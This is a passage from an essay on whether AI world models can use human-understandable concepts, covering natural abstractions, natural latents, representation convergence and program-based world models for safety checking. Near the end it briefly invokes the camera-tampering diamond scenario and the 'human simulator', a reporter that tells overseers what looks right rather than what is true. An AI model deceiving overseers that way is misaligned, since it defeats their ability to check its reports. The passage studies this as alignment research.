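This is a worst-case argument, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. They doubt that people will face a clean mismatch, such as an AI that thinks in atoms while we think in solid objects. They worry more about messy internal structures that nobody would recognize as concepts. In 2021 they were unsure whether matching the AI's ontology to ours was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

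### Writing the world model as a program

If the world model were a program that people could read, they could look up the diamond themselves. Two proposals of this kind rely on people for the vocabulary, though in different ways. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), the terms come from English, which a language model translates into programs about uncertain situations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests that programs written by language models may be "interpretable by default" if the models learned from code that people wrote.

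*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for a "standalone world-model", relies on compression instead. The plan is to search for the shortest description of an enormous dataset, measuring length in a language people already know, such as Python. If Python is badly suited to describing the universe, the shortest description would begin by defining a better language. The plan assumes that the shortest definition would be a chain of small steps, each understandable from the ones before. It also predicts that compression would rule out opaque neural networks, because every parameter would add to the length.

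The plan's main evidence is that people understand complicated things in parts, such as a body as organs, tissues and cells. This shows that some useful knowledge has this structure. But people can also ride a bicycle or recognize a face without being able to explain how, so even human knowledge may not all be readable. A system that learns by compression will also keep an opaque table whenever the table saves more bits than it takes to store.

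The invariance theorem, which the plan also relies on, doesn't show that a readable version would be only a fixed amount longer. The translation it guarantees is an interpreter followed by the original program, so anyone who couldn't read the original couldn't read the translation either. The theorem also limits only the length of the translation, not the computing time needed to find it.

### The case that human concepts would survive

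The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, is the best-known reason to expect a match. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities.
2. Learners that predict well with limited resources will represent those quantities.
3. Human core concepts are among them, because people kept the concepts that predict well.
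4. So a large system that learns from raw data will have terms corresponding to human core concepts.

Researchers could test the first premise by simulating something in great detail and measuring how much information one part gives about a distant part. They could test the second by training very different learners on the same simulation. The third is the hardest to test because they would have to compare the results with concepts people use. The third premise is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts as well as on the outside world.

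Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something close to the second premise. They consider two learners that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

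The first condition means that once you know $\Lambda$, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. The second means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Once you know the temperature, learning about the molecules in one portion of the gas barely helps you predict those in a distant portion, and you can measure the temperature in any sizeable portion.

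If one learner uses a natural latent, the other learner's variables must contain enough information to work it out. Each part of the world contains that information, and the other learner's variables must account for everything the parts share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other learner could use $X_1$ as its hidden variable, so anything guaranteed to be translatable must be recoverable from $X_1$, and likewise from $X_2$.

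An approximate version of the theorem also holds. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. If you have seen only one batch, your average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that a learner that represents only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

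This theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The learners have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and many situations have no natural latent. The theorem also guarantees only that the learners share information, not that they represent it in the same form. For example, in a simulation where the sun's pull is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. A network can therefore predict orbits using the ellipse without using force.

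The guarantee is also weak for the diamond. For "the diamond is in the room" to be a natural latent across several cameras, each camera's picture would have to settle the question by itself. Tampering breaks that condition. If a picture that shows a diamond is wrong one time in a thousand, the average uncertainty is only about 0.01 bits, so the condition still holds approximately, but it can fail in the one case the owner cares about.

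### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell also point to practical evidence. Children learn words from a few examples, networks contain structures that people can interpret, and separately trained networks seem to develop similar representations. The last observation underlies the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable.

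Researchers have disputed all year whether different networks converge on similar representations. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that similarity scores can rise just because networks are wider, or because researchers compare many layers and report the best match. After correcting for this, they found little evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges, but the same items were still close neighbours across networks. For example, two networks might both place "cat" next to "dog" but at different distances from "truck". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise favours convergence in relations over convergence in distances. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction can remove the signs of overall convergence, so whether the overall arrangement converges is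 still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that trained language models were less similar to one another (0.612, where 1 is identical) than untrained networks were (0.864). It concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data, not from a common model of reality. The scores don't establish that conclusion, because the similarity between trained models could still reflect shared concepts even if the similarity between untrained networks does not. Still, the comparison shows that a high score alone is poor evidence of shared concepts.

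Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they share our concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers also need a criterion for what representations are about, and should study how the system uses each one. Two networks could put "cat" next to "dog" because both animals are furry, or because both words appear in the same captions. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in the language models BERT and ELMo and found a partial match with those linguists use. The models distinguished people from other named things, but also separated large numbers from small ones, which the standard categories don't.

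As with the ARC solvers, any agreement between language models could come from the human text they learned from. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) instead studies models that predict the results of actions, and notes that this area is largely unexplored.

### The case that they wouldn't

The opposite argument also has three premises:

| Premise | What could test it |
|---|---|
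| Many vocabularies can make the same predictions | Mathematics settles this, but experiments can show how often learners end up with different ones |
| The shortest vocabulary depends on the tasks | Train one learner on different tasks from the same world and compare its terms |
| It also depends on the learner's data, memory and computing power | Increase each of these and see whether the terms become less human |

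The conclusion is that a system with different tasks and far greater resources will probably learn different primitives from ours.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the first premise famous, and Wentworth and Lorell also start from it. DreamCoder provides some support for the second, since it learned vector operations from equations that physicists had written with vectors. People's concepts also vary with their tasks. Some traditional Pacific navigators follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking how its direction shifts against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the third island's purpose, although they had the same kind of brain and could look at the same sea. They eventually understood it, so different concepts don't rule out translation.

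Whether a learner should add exceptions to a simple rule can depend on how much data it has. Suppose the rule leaves 1 bit to record per observation, and a 10,000-bit table of exceptions reduces that to 0.99. The table saves more bits than it takes up only after a million observations. Someone who makes only 10,000 observations in a lifetime would save 100 bits and should ignore it. A system with a billion observations would save 10 million bits and should keep it, even if nobody can say what the exceptions have in common.

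*AI in a vat* (2025) gives a formal example of the same trade-off. It compresses world models further by using quasi-probabilities, which can be negative. A person can't make sense of a −20% chance that a door is locked. According to the paper, the extra compression makes the models less interpretable.

These examples support only part of the conclusion. The table of exceptions adds to the simple rule without replacing it, so a larger learner might keep the human concept and add many others. The human concepts would disappear only if the learner had a vocabulary that worked better without them, as in Christiano and colleagues' worst case. An experiment on the third premise should therefore check whether new terms appear and whether the old ones remain. NEO's experiments are a small start, but its codes matched the designers' operations best on a grid that already had natural units.

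The case that human concepts would survive in primitives learned at scale currently seems stronger for concepts such as temperature and solid objects, which leave the same evidence in many places. The case against seems stronger for concepts that depend on human purposes, such as "harm", and safety rules use many of these.

### Choosing the terms on purpose

People can supply the primitives themselves instead of waiting to find out whether primitives learned at scale would match human concepts. Having to make primitives by hand is an advantage if the aim is a model that people can read, though in 2021 Mitchell counted it as a weakness of program induction.

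Part of Mitchell's assessment is now out of date, because language models let systems like WorldCoder work without a new small language for each problem. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to a complex environment with random events, where the learner gets few interactions and no human guidance. Mitchell also called the ARC challenge "wide open" when the best entries solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but that description no longer fits the original ARC.

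But people still supply much of the knowledge. Khan and colleagues' programs predict the properties of predefined objects, such as the position of a particular zombie. *PatchWorld* (2026) includes a machine-written program for a household game that uses terms such as "receptacles", "inventory" and "current location". The game's commands, such as taking an object from a receptacle, already contain most of that vocabulary, so the program has human concepts even though nobody designed a special language for it.

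*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a practical reason for choosing the terms deliberately. It proposes checking an AI system's actions against a world model and a safety rule. If the rule is that the system must not harm people, the world model must be able to represent people and harm, even if it predicts well without them. Engineers already write such models by hand for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, though the paper expresses doubt that this is possible for something like the world economy.

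A less complete option keeps a neural network but gives parts of it a fixed meaning. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* proposes arranging a network's internal variables by physical role. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) proposes checkpoints where a person can read and change what the system is using, and so trace an error to a particular step. Both would make the chosen terms easier to inspect, but the network could still carry important information outside those terms.

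### What a readable model may leave out

A model whose only terms are "camera", "door", "robber" and "diamond" can't represent an attack on the camera's transistors. It would predict that the diamond is safe, and anyone could follow its reasoning. The ARC results suggest that the choice of vocabulary may reduce accuracy less than the requirement to write a program at all, but people designed those puzzles around human concepts. A human vocabulary could reduce accuracy much more in models of proteins or economies.

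*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that readability and accuracy may conflict, especially for models of human behaviour. It suggests listing everything a person might do, without trying to predict which of these they will do. This keeps the model simple but can make the safety check too strict to be useful. For example, if the model assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, nobody can prove that a self-driving car is safe at normal speeds. The paper also argues that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, which may be true, but those models needn't be readable.

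Designers could add transistors to the vocabulary, and then whatever else improves the predictions. The model would become more accurate, but it could also become as long as PoE-World's. Reading 1,000 rules at a minute each would take a person about 17 hours, but checking how every pair of rules interacts, at a minute per pair, would take 347 days without a break. A program with well-separated parts has fewer interactions to check, which is why *Research Agenda* calls for a strict hierarchy. PoE-World lacks this separation because any of its rules can change the combined prediction.

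Readability can also give false confidence. *PatchWorld* warns that a machine-written model can look interpretable and still contain wrong rules or leave out something hidden. One wrong rule could be "if the camera shows the diamond, the diamond is in the room". Most reviewers would probably accept it because people normally reason this way, but it makes the same mistake as the human simulator.
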